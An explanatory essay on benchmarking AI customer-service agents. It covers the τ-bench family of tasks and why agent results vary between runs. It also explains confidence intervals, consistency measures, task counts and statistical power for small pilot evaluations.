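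The phone also makes the simulator less likely to invent answers. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the simulated customer has to look and can report what the software returns. In hand-checked conversations, the simulator made errors serious enough to block the task in 6% of telecom cases, compared with 12% in retail and 13% in airline.

The researchers made the telecom tasks by combining small components, each with code that creates a problem, code that fixes it and code that tests whether the fix worked. This produced 2,285 tasks, and software confirmed that each was solved once all the fixes had been applied and not before. The benchmark uses 114 of them. The grader tests only the final state, for example whether the phone has service, regardless of the steps the agent took.

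This removes much of the guesswork about correct answers, but it makes the mix of tasks artificial. The 114 tasks were chosen to balance problem types and numbers of components, and every task combines at least two components. Many real callers presumably have only one thing wrong with their phone, and an agent could do much better with them than on these tasks.

With GPT-4.1 as both agent and simulated customer, the success rate was 74% in retail, 56% in airline and 34% in telecom. Barres and colleagues then gave the agent all the tools, including the customer's, along with a written description of the problem, so that it had nobody to guide. This raised the telecom success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Both models could solve a good number of problems that they couldn't talk a customer through. A pilot that gives the agent complete written requests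 would miss this weakness.

The telecom tasks also include different kinds of customer. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with her phone, and another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets confused by technical terms. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the simulator had no description of the customer, agents did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes worse, which suggests that omitting the description doesn't make a test neutral.

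### τ³-bench adds banking, voice and corrections

In March 2026, *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) added a banking domain and spoken conversations, and corrected the existing airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from outside audits, notably one by Amazon, and from contributors including Anthropic. The corrections replaced wrong expected actions and removed ambiguities, so scores from before and after them aren't strictly comparable, even within the same domain.

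The original agents had the whole rulebook in their prompts, but few companies can fit all their internal documents in one. In the banking domain of *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to search for the rules in a collection of 698 documents on accounts, cards and procedures. The 97 tasks need 18.6 of these documents on average. The agent starts with 14 tools, and another 51 appear only in the documents, so it has to find the right page before it can use one of them.

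The rules interact, so an agent that acts too quickly can fail. One customer asks to dispute a card transaction and to raise her credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order she makes them fails. In another task, the customer falsely claims that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money, and many agents paid her without checking.

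The best agent in the paper, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded on 25.5% of banking tasks. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers put exactly those documents in the prompt, the best result was still only 39.7%, from Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested agents with no access to the documents, much as the 2024 experiment had tested agents without the policy. These agents succeeded on about 2% of tasks, and only because two tasks test whether an agent avoids making up information that isn't there. Agents can complete almost none of the banking tasks by common sense, which was enough for most of GPT-4o's retail successes.

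*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. The simulated callers have accents, call from noisy places, interrupt and say "mm-hmm" while the agent is talking. A language model judges whether the agent gave the required facts, because a text search for "54.04" works poorly on spoken language. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI succeeded on 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and on 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. GPT-5 with reasoning succeeded on 85% when the tasks were in text.

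Sound explains only part of that difference. A text agent can reason for a minute before answering, but a wait that long would annoy a caller. Sierra reports that text models that don't reason first score about 54%, close to the best voice agent with clear audio. In realistic calls, agents most often failed at the start, when they misheard a name or an email address and couldn't identify the customer. A company that tested its agent only by chat would not discover this problem before putting it on the phone.

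### Scores in late 2026

"A τ-bench score" can now mean several different things. The table gives early and recent results together with the model that played the customer.

| Version and domain | Agent's model | User simulator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, June 2024 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 61.2% |
| τ-bench airline, June 2024 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench telecom, June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | 49% |
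| τ²-bench telecom, latest | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 | Qwen3 235B | 99.1% |
| τ²-bench retail, latest | Claude Opus 4.6 | not stated | 91.9% |
| τ³-bench banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 25.5% |
| τ³-bench banking, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% |

The original airline tasks have no current score worth quoting because Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard is no longer updated. The retail figure comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* page, which collects 23 scores and lists none as verified. These scores are good enough to show that the retail tasks have become easy for strong models, but not to rank those models.

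The latest telecom scores come from *τ²-Bench Telecom*, a page by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. The firm runs each of the 114 tasks three times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a score of 99.1% means three failures in 342 runs. The test can hardly separate good agents any more, and the firm has replaced it with banking as its main τ-bench test.

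Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Each score is an average over five runs of all 97 tasks. The three scores are less than one task apart, so their order means very little.

The best published banking score has doubled since March. It was 37.4% in May, according to *news*, the dated list on Barres's website. Better models probably explain most of the rise, but the measurement also changed. Artificial Analysis uses a different simulated customer and different search tools from those in the March paper, and it moved to a new version of the tasks and grader in August. The search tools probably matter least, because GPT-5.2 scored between 23% and 26% in March with every search method Shi and colleagues gave it. Separating the other causes would require running GPT-5.2 under the current set-up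 or Qwen3.8 Max under the old one.

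## Why the same agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next

The τ-bench paper analyzes the mistakes in a single GPT-4o run, which scored four percentage points above the model's average on the same retail tasks. Differences like this come from randomness in the model, the tools, the simulated customer and sometimes the grader.

### Sources of variation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one. At temperature 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model calculated. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens more strongly, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. In principle, an agent at temperature 0 should write the same text every time it receives the same messages.

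In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a common 16-bit number format. The next number above 1 that this format can hold is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds them one at a time, each is too small to change the total, which stays at 1.

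The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is processing together. A model provider groups its customers' requests into batches, whose size changes with demand. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, considers this the main reason identical requests get different outputs (quoted in Willison, 2025). The airline's agent could therefore word a reply differently because the provider's other customers were sending many requests at that moment.

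Rounding changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost equally likely. In a pair of answers from Yuan and colleagues, the model preferred "know" to "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one answer, and "have" to "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found that numerical effects are negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

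To see how much this can affect scores, Yuan and colleagues ran small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With 16-bit numbers, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, but it didn't vary at all with 32-bit numbers. On a different mathematics test, the same model's standard deviation with 16-bit numbers was only about 1 point. The researchers changed the hardware on purpose, and the models used no tools, so the airline can't use these figures to estimate how much its own results would vary from day to day.

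*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that special software can make a model's outputs identical, though with drawbacks. The provider would have to install it, since customers who rent access to a model don't control the servers. Customers can't even set the temperature on many reasoning models. Rabanser and colleagues had to leave these models at their default settings and set the others to 0.

Tools add variation of their own. A web search can return different results an hour later, a page can time out, and a service can refuse requests that arrive too quickly. All of this affects GAIA agents, whereas τ-bench's tools are predictable. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. That experiment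 varied resources deliberately, but day-to-day changes in server load could cause smaller differences between runs.

In τ-bench, the simulated customer is another source of variation. She may give her order number at once in one run and wait for the agent to ask in the next. Because the agent then receives different messages, no setting on the agent alone can make the two runs identical. Rabanser and colleagues repeated τ-bench runs but didn't measure how much of the variation came from the customer.

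GAIA and the original τ-bench grade with ordinary code, which adds no variation. A language model used as a grader may judge the same answer correct one time and wrong the next.

### How a small difference spreads

A model calculates the probabilities for the next token from all the text so far, so once two runs differ in one token, all the later probabilities can differ too. In an ordinary chat this may change only the wording of the answer, but in an agent, different wording can lead to a different tool call, which returns different information for the agent to use in planning its next steps.

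*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect of randomness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. The researchers ran all twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on every task, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

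One task was to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a long list. Two runs of the same agent at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, but then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code, found the right place and succeeded.

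Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who tests an agent once before a change and once after it could easily see a gain of two or three points even if the change had no effect. Repeating everything is expensive, so some researchers repeat only part of an experiment. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) ran each configuration once per task in its main experiment, then repeated part of it to see how much the results varied.

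The next table gives the average score for each pair of model and scaffold, followed in brackets by the standard deviation across the ten runs in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
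| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread for any of the six pairs and increased it for four, though ten runs are too few to be sure of the increase. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 to 15 points, so an evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for a steadier score may test a much weaker agent than the one customers will use. The setting seems to work better on short tasks without tools. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, reports that temperature 0 greatly reduced variance, and that the remaining variation was limited to a few items where the model's top answers were almost equally likely.

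The median standard deviation in the coding study was 1.5 points, measured over 500 tasks. The airline's pilot had 20 tasks, one twenty-fifth as many. With 20 tasks of the same kind, random variation between runs alone would give a standard deviation about five times as large, or 7.5 points, which is one and a half tasks.

Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent scaffold, the median first difference came at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. The wording diverged there, but the outcome may have been decided later. Long, randomly sampled texts nearly always differ near the start, even when both runs succeed. The Django case is good evidence that an early phrase can matter, but Bjarnason and colleagues don't measure how often it does. They also studied only coding, so their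 range of 2.2 to 6.0 points may not apply to GAIA or τ-bench.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared runs by their tool calls instead of their tokens. He ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. When two runs differed, they first diverged within the first two steps in 60% of cases. However, even the tasks he classed as hard took only about three tool calls on average, so runs had few later steps in which to diverge.

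He found that 90.2% of runs were correct where an agent used much the same tools in the same order from run to run, compared with 61.2% where the sequence varied more. The tasks themselves may explain part of this gap, since a vague request could make an agent both less consistent and less often correct. Differences in the inputs to the tools, such as the wording of a search, had no clear relation to success. That probably doesn't hold for τ-bench, where one wrong input, such as the wrong credit card for a refund, is enough to fail the task.

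An early mistake can also spoil later work that was otherwise correct. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to enter a company as a customer in accounting software, then record its invoices and a payment. The agent also filled in the name of a contact person, and the software created a customer record for her instead of the company. The agent attached the invoices and the payment to that record, saw the balance it expected and moved on. It lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of the mistake, although the customer record itself was worth only 1.

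Even without such knock-on effects, a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task. SaaS-Bench calculates that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checks has only a 54% chance of passing them all, so it would fail the whole task on nearly half its runs.

### Repeated runs on GAIA and τ-bench

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Every model often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another. Outcomes were generally more consistent on τ-bench, probably because an agent can do fewer things there than on the open web. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, which the researchers think is probably because these models failed them every time.

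An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a measure of consistency needs careful interpretation. One that evaluators borrow from psychology and medicine is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It divides the variation in outcomes into two parts. The between-task variance is the spread of per-task success probabilities across tasks. The within-task variance is the spread of outcomes across repeated runs of the same task. For a task with success probability p, this is p(1 − p), which is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if it succeeds half the time. The evaluator averages it over tasks and calculates

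ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The first three agents in this table all have a success rate of 70%.

| Hypothetical agent | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 14 of 20 tasks and always fails six | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% chance on ten tasks, 50% on the other ten | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 70% chance on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
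| 95% chance on every task | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task has an ICC of 0, and so does an agent with a 95% chance on every task, because neither has any between-task variance. Yet the first agent is erratic and the second almost always succeeds. A low ICC can therefore mean that an agent is erratic or that the tasks are similar in difficulty, and the within-task variance shows which.

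In the largest repetition study on GAIA, Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on every validation question. They report the success rates, the ICC and the between-task variance, from which the last two columns below are calculated. The final column gives the chance that two runs of the same question have different outcomes, which is twice the within-task variance.

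| Level and model | Success rate | ICC | Within-task variance | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 16% |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 11% |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 12% |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 13% |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 9% |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 19% |

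At Level 3, GPT-5 had higher within-task variance than GPT-4o and was about twice as likely to succeed on one run and fail on the next. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the rise in ICC, from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, as a large gain in consistency. GPT-4o had the lowest ICC in the table but also the steadiest outcomes, because it failed nearly every Level 3 question on nearly every run. GPT-5 solved far more of these questions and is clearly the better agent, but a buyer would be mistaken to take its higher ICC as a sign of steadier results.

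The ICC also takes many runs to estimate. For GPT-4o at Level 3, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question and fell to 0.304 with 64. With few runs, luck makes the questions look more different than they are, which raises the estimated between-task variance. The estimate settled after about 8 to 16 runs at Levels 1 and 2 and about 32 at Level 3, far more than most pilots can run.

Some of the variation in this study may not come from the agents. The researchers used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to grade the answers instead of GAIA's own scoring code. They expected it to add very little variation but didn't formally check whether it graded the same answer the same way each time. They also counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure, so a slow connection could turn a success into a failure. The time limit is reasonable if a late answer is useless to the customer, but it means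 the figures reflect the whole set-up and not just the model's choices.

### Does a single correct answer make GAIA robust?

Mialon and colleagues call GAIA "robust to the randomness of token generation", which is fair as a claim about grading. Yagubyan found that fewer than 5% of final responses matched word for word, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. Grading by comparing whole responses would therefore not work, but GAIA grades only the final answer.

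The agent still has to find that answer, and randomness affects whether it does. Based on the figures above, two runs of GPT-5 would disagree on about 22 of the 165 validation questions. Slow connections and the model grader may account for some of these disagreements, but they would have to account for nearly all of them for the claim to hold. Rabanser and colleagues used exact matching on GAIA, and outcomes still varied from run to run.

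Exact matching can add to the variation, because an agent that writes "Saint Petersburg" on one run and "St. Petersburg" on the next passes only one of the two runs.

In the original GAIA paper, Mialon and colleagues ran each system that had an API three times and averaged the results, although Mustahsan and colleagues say the paper reported single-run accuracy. GPT-4 with plugins had no API, so Mialon's team entered its questions by hand, and the averaging didn't cover its well-known score of 15%.

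## What a few dozen tasks can show about a success rate

If the airline's 20 tasks were a random sample of its customers' requests, 14 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 85%. An agent at the top of that range might be worth deploying, but one at the bottom would fail about half of the customers' requests. Running the same tasks again narrows the range much less than most people expect.

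### Fourteen out of 20, and 20 out of 20

The range from 48% to 85% is a 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method, which dates from 1927. Miller's textbook formula, which gave 50% to 90%, calculates the standard error as if the observed 70% were the true rate. Wilson's method instead gives each candidate rate its own standard error. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error for 20 tasks would be only 6.7 points, and a score of 70% would be three standard errors away. Wilson's interval therefore excludes 90%, although the textbook one reaches it. For an observed score p and n tasks, with z = 1.96, the formula is

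interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 out of 20, the choice of formula changes little. For 20 out of 20 it changes everything, because p(1 − p) is then zero, and so is the textbook standard error. The interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 20 tasks had proved the agent perfect. With 17, 18 or 19 successes, its upper end is above 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both faults on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval when there are many questions.)

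These faults are common when agents perform well. An agent with a true success rate of 95% passes every task in 36% of 20-task pilots (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The textbook 95% interval misses the true rate in all of those pilots, so for such an agent it contains the true rate at most 64% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that treats all success rates as equally likely before the test. For 14 successes in 20 tasks, these two intervals are almost the same. Miller recommends the textbook formula for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands. They decline to name a cutoff, but τ-bench's 50 airline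 tasks are surely too few. Wilson's formula is also no harder to use.

An agent that passes every task in a small evaluation can still have a substantial failure rate. If it fails on a share f of all requests, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tasks is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect score, at one-sided 95% confidence.

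| Tasks passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 165 | 1.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

An agent that passes all 20 tasks might still fail one customer in seven. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 different tasks with no failures, or 473 with one. Running 20 tasks 15 times each makes 300 runs but doesn't give the same assurance.

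### The variance of a score

To see why, suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random and runs each T times. The success probabilities differ from task to task with the between-task variance, written σ_b². The luck of one run has the within-task variance, written σ_w², and averaging over T independent runs reduces that to σ_w²/T. The two variances add up, and averaging over n independently drawn tasks divides the sum by n:

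variance of the score = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With one run per task, the variance formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n, because the two variances of a pass-or-fail task add up to p(1 − p). Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, so reducing the first requires more tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues report a between-task variance of 0.160 for GPT-5 on GAIA's 26 Level 3 questions, and the within-task variance was about 0.094. With one run per question, the standard error of GPT-5's estimated success rate on questions of this kind is √(0.254/26), or 9.9 percentage points. With 64 runs per question, it is 7.9 points, so the extra 1,638 runs reduce it by only two points. Running 41 different Level 3 questions once each would have given the same precision as running the 26 questions 64 times each.

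Treating all 1,664 runs as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 points, less than a sixth of the correct value. Miller warns against this pooling because several answers to the same question aren't independent draws. Mustahsan and colleagues print the pooled formula in their section on confidence intervals, but their published interval for GPT-5 at Level 3, 28.1% to 60.4%, is far too wide to have come from it. They evidently used the differences between questions instead.

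Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem either, even if it makes an agent repeatable. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-task variance is then 1/12 and the within-task variance 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each question becomes a certain success or a certain failure. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, so a single run is as uncertain as before, and reruns no longer reduce that uncertainty.

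The formula also assumes that tasks are drawn independently, which is false when several are versions of the same task. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by repeatedly drawing small tests from larger ones. On a set of school mathematics problems made from templates, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the test used ten variants from each of ten templates. If an airline turns five real requests into 20 tasks by changing the names and dates, its pilot provides little more information than five tasks would.

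Resemblance between tasks matters less in SWE-bench Verified, whose coding tasks come from 12 software projects. Qiu used the stored results of 129 agents. With 40 random tasks, the standard deviation of the success rate was 7.1 points. With 20 tasks from each of two projects, it was 9.0 points, so Qiu estimates that those 40 tasks gave about as precise a result as 26 random ones. The figure for random tasks also agrees with the simple formula. A standard deviation of 7.1 points for 40 tasks implies about 10 points for 20, which is what the formula gives for the airline tasks.

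### When the list itself is the target

A developer who runs regression tests cares only about the tasks on the list. Those tasks stay the same each time the test is repeated, so the σ_b²/n term drops out and only σ_w²/(nT) remains. This makes NIST's "benchmark accuracy" much easier to estimate than its "generalized accuracy", as the figures for GPT-5 at Level 3 show.

| Runs per question | Standard error for further questions like these | Standard error for these 26 questions only |
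|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 2 | 8.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 8.4 points | 3.0 points |
| 8 | 8.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 64 | 7.9 points | 0.8 points |

Sixty-four runs measure GPT-5's success rate on the 26 questions to within one or two percentage points, but its success rate on Level 3 questions in general could still be 30% or 60%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST publication behind these definitions, also fits a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The model estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every system. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging, but it requires extra assumptions about the data. A company with one agent and 20 tasks has far less data for fitting such a model.

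The same analysis separates the variance between runs of the same question from the variance between questions, which can differ even when scores match. NIST describes a group of models that averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether an argument is logically valid. Results on any single table question were more consistent across runs, but results varied more from one table question to another. Repeating runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic problems, while adding questions would improve it more for the table problems.

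Published advice on how many tasks are "enough" is often about matching the result on a fixed list of tasks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays stored results from public agent benchmarks to find how small a subset would have led to the same decision as the full benchmark. The paper states in its limitations section that this doesn't estimate performance on future tasks. A subset of 40 tasks can lead to the same decision as the full set of 100, and that decision can still be wrong for a buyer whose customers ask for other things.

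### More tasks or more runs

Suppose the airline has a limit of 100 runs. The second term of the formula stays the same however the airline divides them between tasks and repeat runs, so only σ_b²/n changes. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should use as many different tasks as possible and repeat runs only when the tasks run out. In their example of 400 runs, where the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

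How much the airline gains by running 100 tasks once each, instead of 20 tasks five times each, depends on how much its agent's chance of passing varies between tasks. If the agent has a 90% chance of passing each task in one half and a 50% chance in the other half, the standard error is 6.1 percentage points with 20 tasks and 4.6 with 100. If it always passes 70% of the tasks and always fails the rest, the standard errors are 10.2 and 4.6 points, because the airline learns nothing from the four extra runs of each task.

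One reason not to follow this rule all the way to one run per task is that a single run can't show how much a task's outcome varies between runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task agree, one run per task gives the exact score on that list, but an evaluator who has seen only one run can't know that they agree. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of repeated runs on coding problems, recommends a pilot with two or three runs per problem, partly for this reason. It also recommends computing intervals by resampling whole problems, never individual runs.

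The other is that a new task usually costs far more than another run. A GAIA question took about two hours of annotators' time, while one run of a τ-bench retail task cost $0.61 in 2024. For a fixed total budget, the variance is lowest when

T = √( (σ_w²/σ_b²) × (cost of a new task / cost of one run) )

With GPT-5's Level 3 variances, this gives an optimum of about four runs per question if a new question costs 25 times as much as a run, and about eight if it costs 100 times as much. Running 26 questions 64 times each is not the best way to learn how GPT-5 handles Level 3 questions in general at any plausible price, but it is a very good way to study the variation between runs, which was the experiment's purpose.

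### Telling a 60% agent from a 70% agent

Many pilots are meant to help choose between two agents. Suppose the agents' true success rates are 60% and 70%, and the airline runs each agent once on a separate random sample of 20 tasks. The weaker agent will get the higher score about one time in five, and the two will tie about one time in ten.

Statisticians plan such comparisons by their power, which is the chance that the test will detect a real difference of a given size. The usual target is 80%, with at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. For separate samples with one run per task, the number of tasks per agent is

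n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 350

GAIA's public set and the original τ-bench each have only 165 tasks. When two agents each run 165 tasks, the true gap between their success rates would have to be about 15 points to be detected reliably. With 20 tasks each, the chance of detecting a ten-point gap is roughly 10%.

The airline can compare the agents much more precisely by giving both the same tasks. A difficult task then tends to lower both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. The difference depends only on the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. Suppose one agent passes 14 of 20 tasks and the other passes 12, with 11 passed by both. The first agent passed three tasks that the second failed, and the second passed one that the first failed. Two equally good agents would often split four such tasks three to one.

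McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, calculates how often a fair coin would split the disagreements at least as unevenly. Five disagreements that all favour one agent aren't significant at the 5% level, because a coin lands the same way five times in a row 6.25% of the time. Six are, because the chance falls to 3.1%. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) uses this to derive the smallest gap in success rate that the exact test can detect on n tasks, which is 6/n. For the airline's 20 tasks, that is 30 percentage points. For the 33 tasks of AssistantBench, a test of web browsing, it is 18.2 points, but only 15.2 points separated the best agent in the study from the worst. With those scores, no two agents could have differed significantly on that benchmark, whichever tasks each had solved.

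In practice, each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, so the gap needed to tell them apart is larger than the floor. On a 48-task version of SWE-bench, the floor is 12.5 points, but 80% power required a gap of 20.7 points in simulations that used the observed pattern of disagreements. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates the best case for a small improvement, where a change fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none. A comparison on 60 tasks would detect that improvement about 8% of the time, and 80% power would take 157 tasks.

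Pairing divides the required number of tasks by about 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The median factor would reduce the 350 tasks to about 165, the size of GAIA's whole public set, and the lowest would reduce them to about 265. If the better agent passed every task the weaker one did and another 10% of the tasks, about 80 would be enough. The reduction for agents may well be smaller than the median, because the models in the study answered ordinary test questions, and random variation between agent runs weakens the correlation.

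Repeated runs are worth more here than when measuring a single agent. Pairing removes much of the between-task variance, so the luck of the runs makes up a larger share of what is left. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from one run per model to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. (He takes the remaining between-task variance to be 1/9, but the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes actually gives 1/12. The figures should be 12.9 and 6.8, which makes his point slightly stronger.)

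If the aim is to measure the success rate on only the listed tasks, the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks each of two agents needs to detect a difference between them, at 5% significance and 80% power. The columns show the results for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they observed between runs.

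| True improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |
| 10 points | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

According to the table, nine runs per agent can show a two-point improvement on those 500 tasks, but the improvement might not carry over to 500 others. The table's smallest entries are also valid only if the evaluator already knows the standard deviation, which they can't estimate from one run. Smaller tests need more runs to detect the same improvement. With the standard deviation of 7.5 points calculated earlier for 20 such tasks, nine runs per agent would only be enough to detect a ten-point improvement.

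An airline that has to choose between two equally priced agents may not need a statistically significant difference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison, which gives the probability that one agent is better. For 14 successes against 12, that probability is about 74% if the pairing is ignored. The airline could reasonably choose the first agent on that basis, but 74% is weak support for telling the board that it is better.

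### The case for a few good tasks

Yao and colleagues defend τ-bench's small set of tasks by arguing that running them many times "can reliably reveal rich insights" into models and methods. Everything above about the number of tasks counts against this argument, but their own results support it on several questions.

Large differences show up clearly. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 41 points apart on the 115 retail tasks, which is about seven standard errors even without accounting for the pairing and the repeated runs. GPT-4o's airline score fell 22 points without the policy document, nearly three standard errors by the same cautious calculation, with only 50 tasks. A new set of airline tasks written in the same way would very likely show a drop too. In retail, the drop without the document was 4.4 points, less than its standard error of 6.5. Accounting for the pairing would reduce the standard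 error, but probably not enough to establish that the document made any difference in retail.

A few dozen tasks can't reliably rank agents with similar success rates. Five models scored between 31.6% and 35.2% on the airline tasks, a spread of less than two tasks out of 50. With three runs per task, the standard error of GPT-4o's 35.2% is between 3.9 and 6.8 percentage points, depending on how much of the variance is between tasks. The five models could easily finish in a different order on another 50 tasks. Running the same 50 tasks more times would show only which model is best at those tasks.

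A small set of tasks is probably most useful for studying failed runs. One clear example is enough to show that an agent can use up a customer's only exchange on the first of two items, and developers can start fixing that without statistics. But a small set gives only a rough estimate of how common such mistakes are. Nine of the 36 agent failures that the researchers examined were wrong decisions about the rules, and the Wilson interval for that share runs from 14% to 41%. A small set can also miss a problem. A fault that affects 5% of requests has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in 20 tasks.

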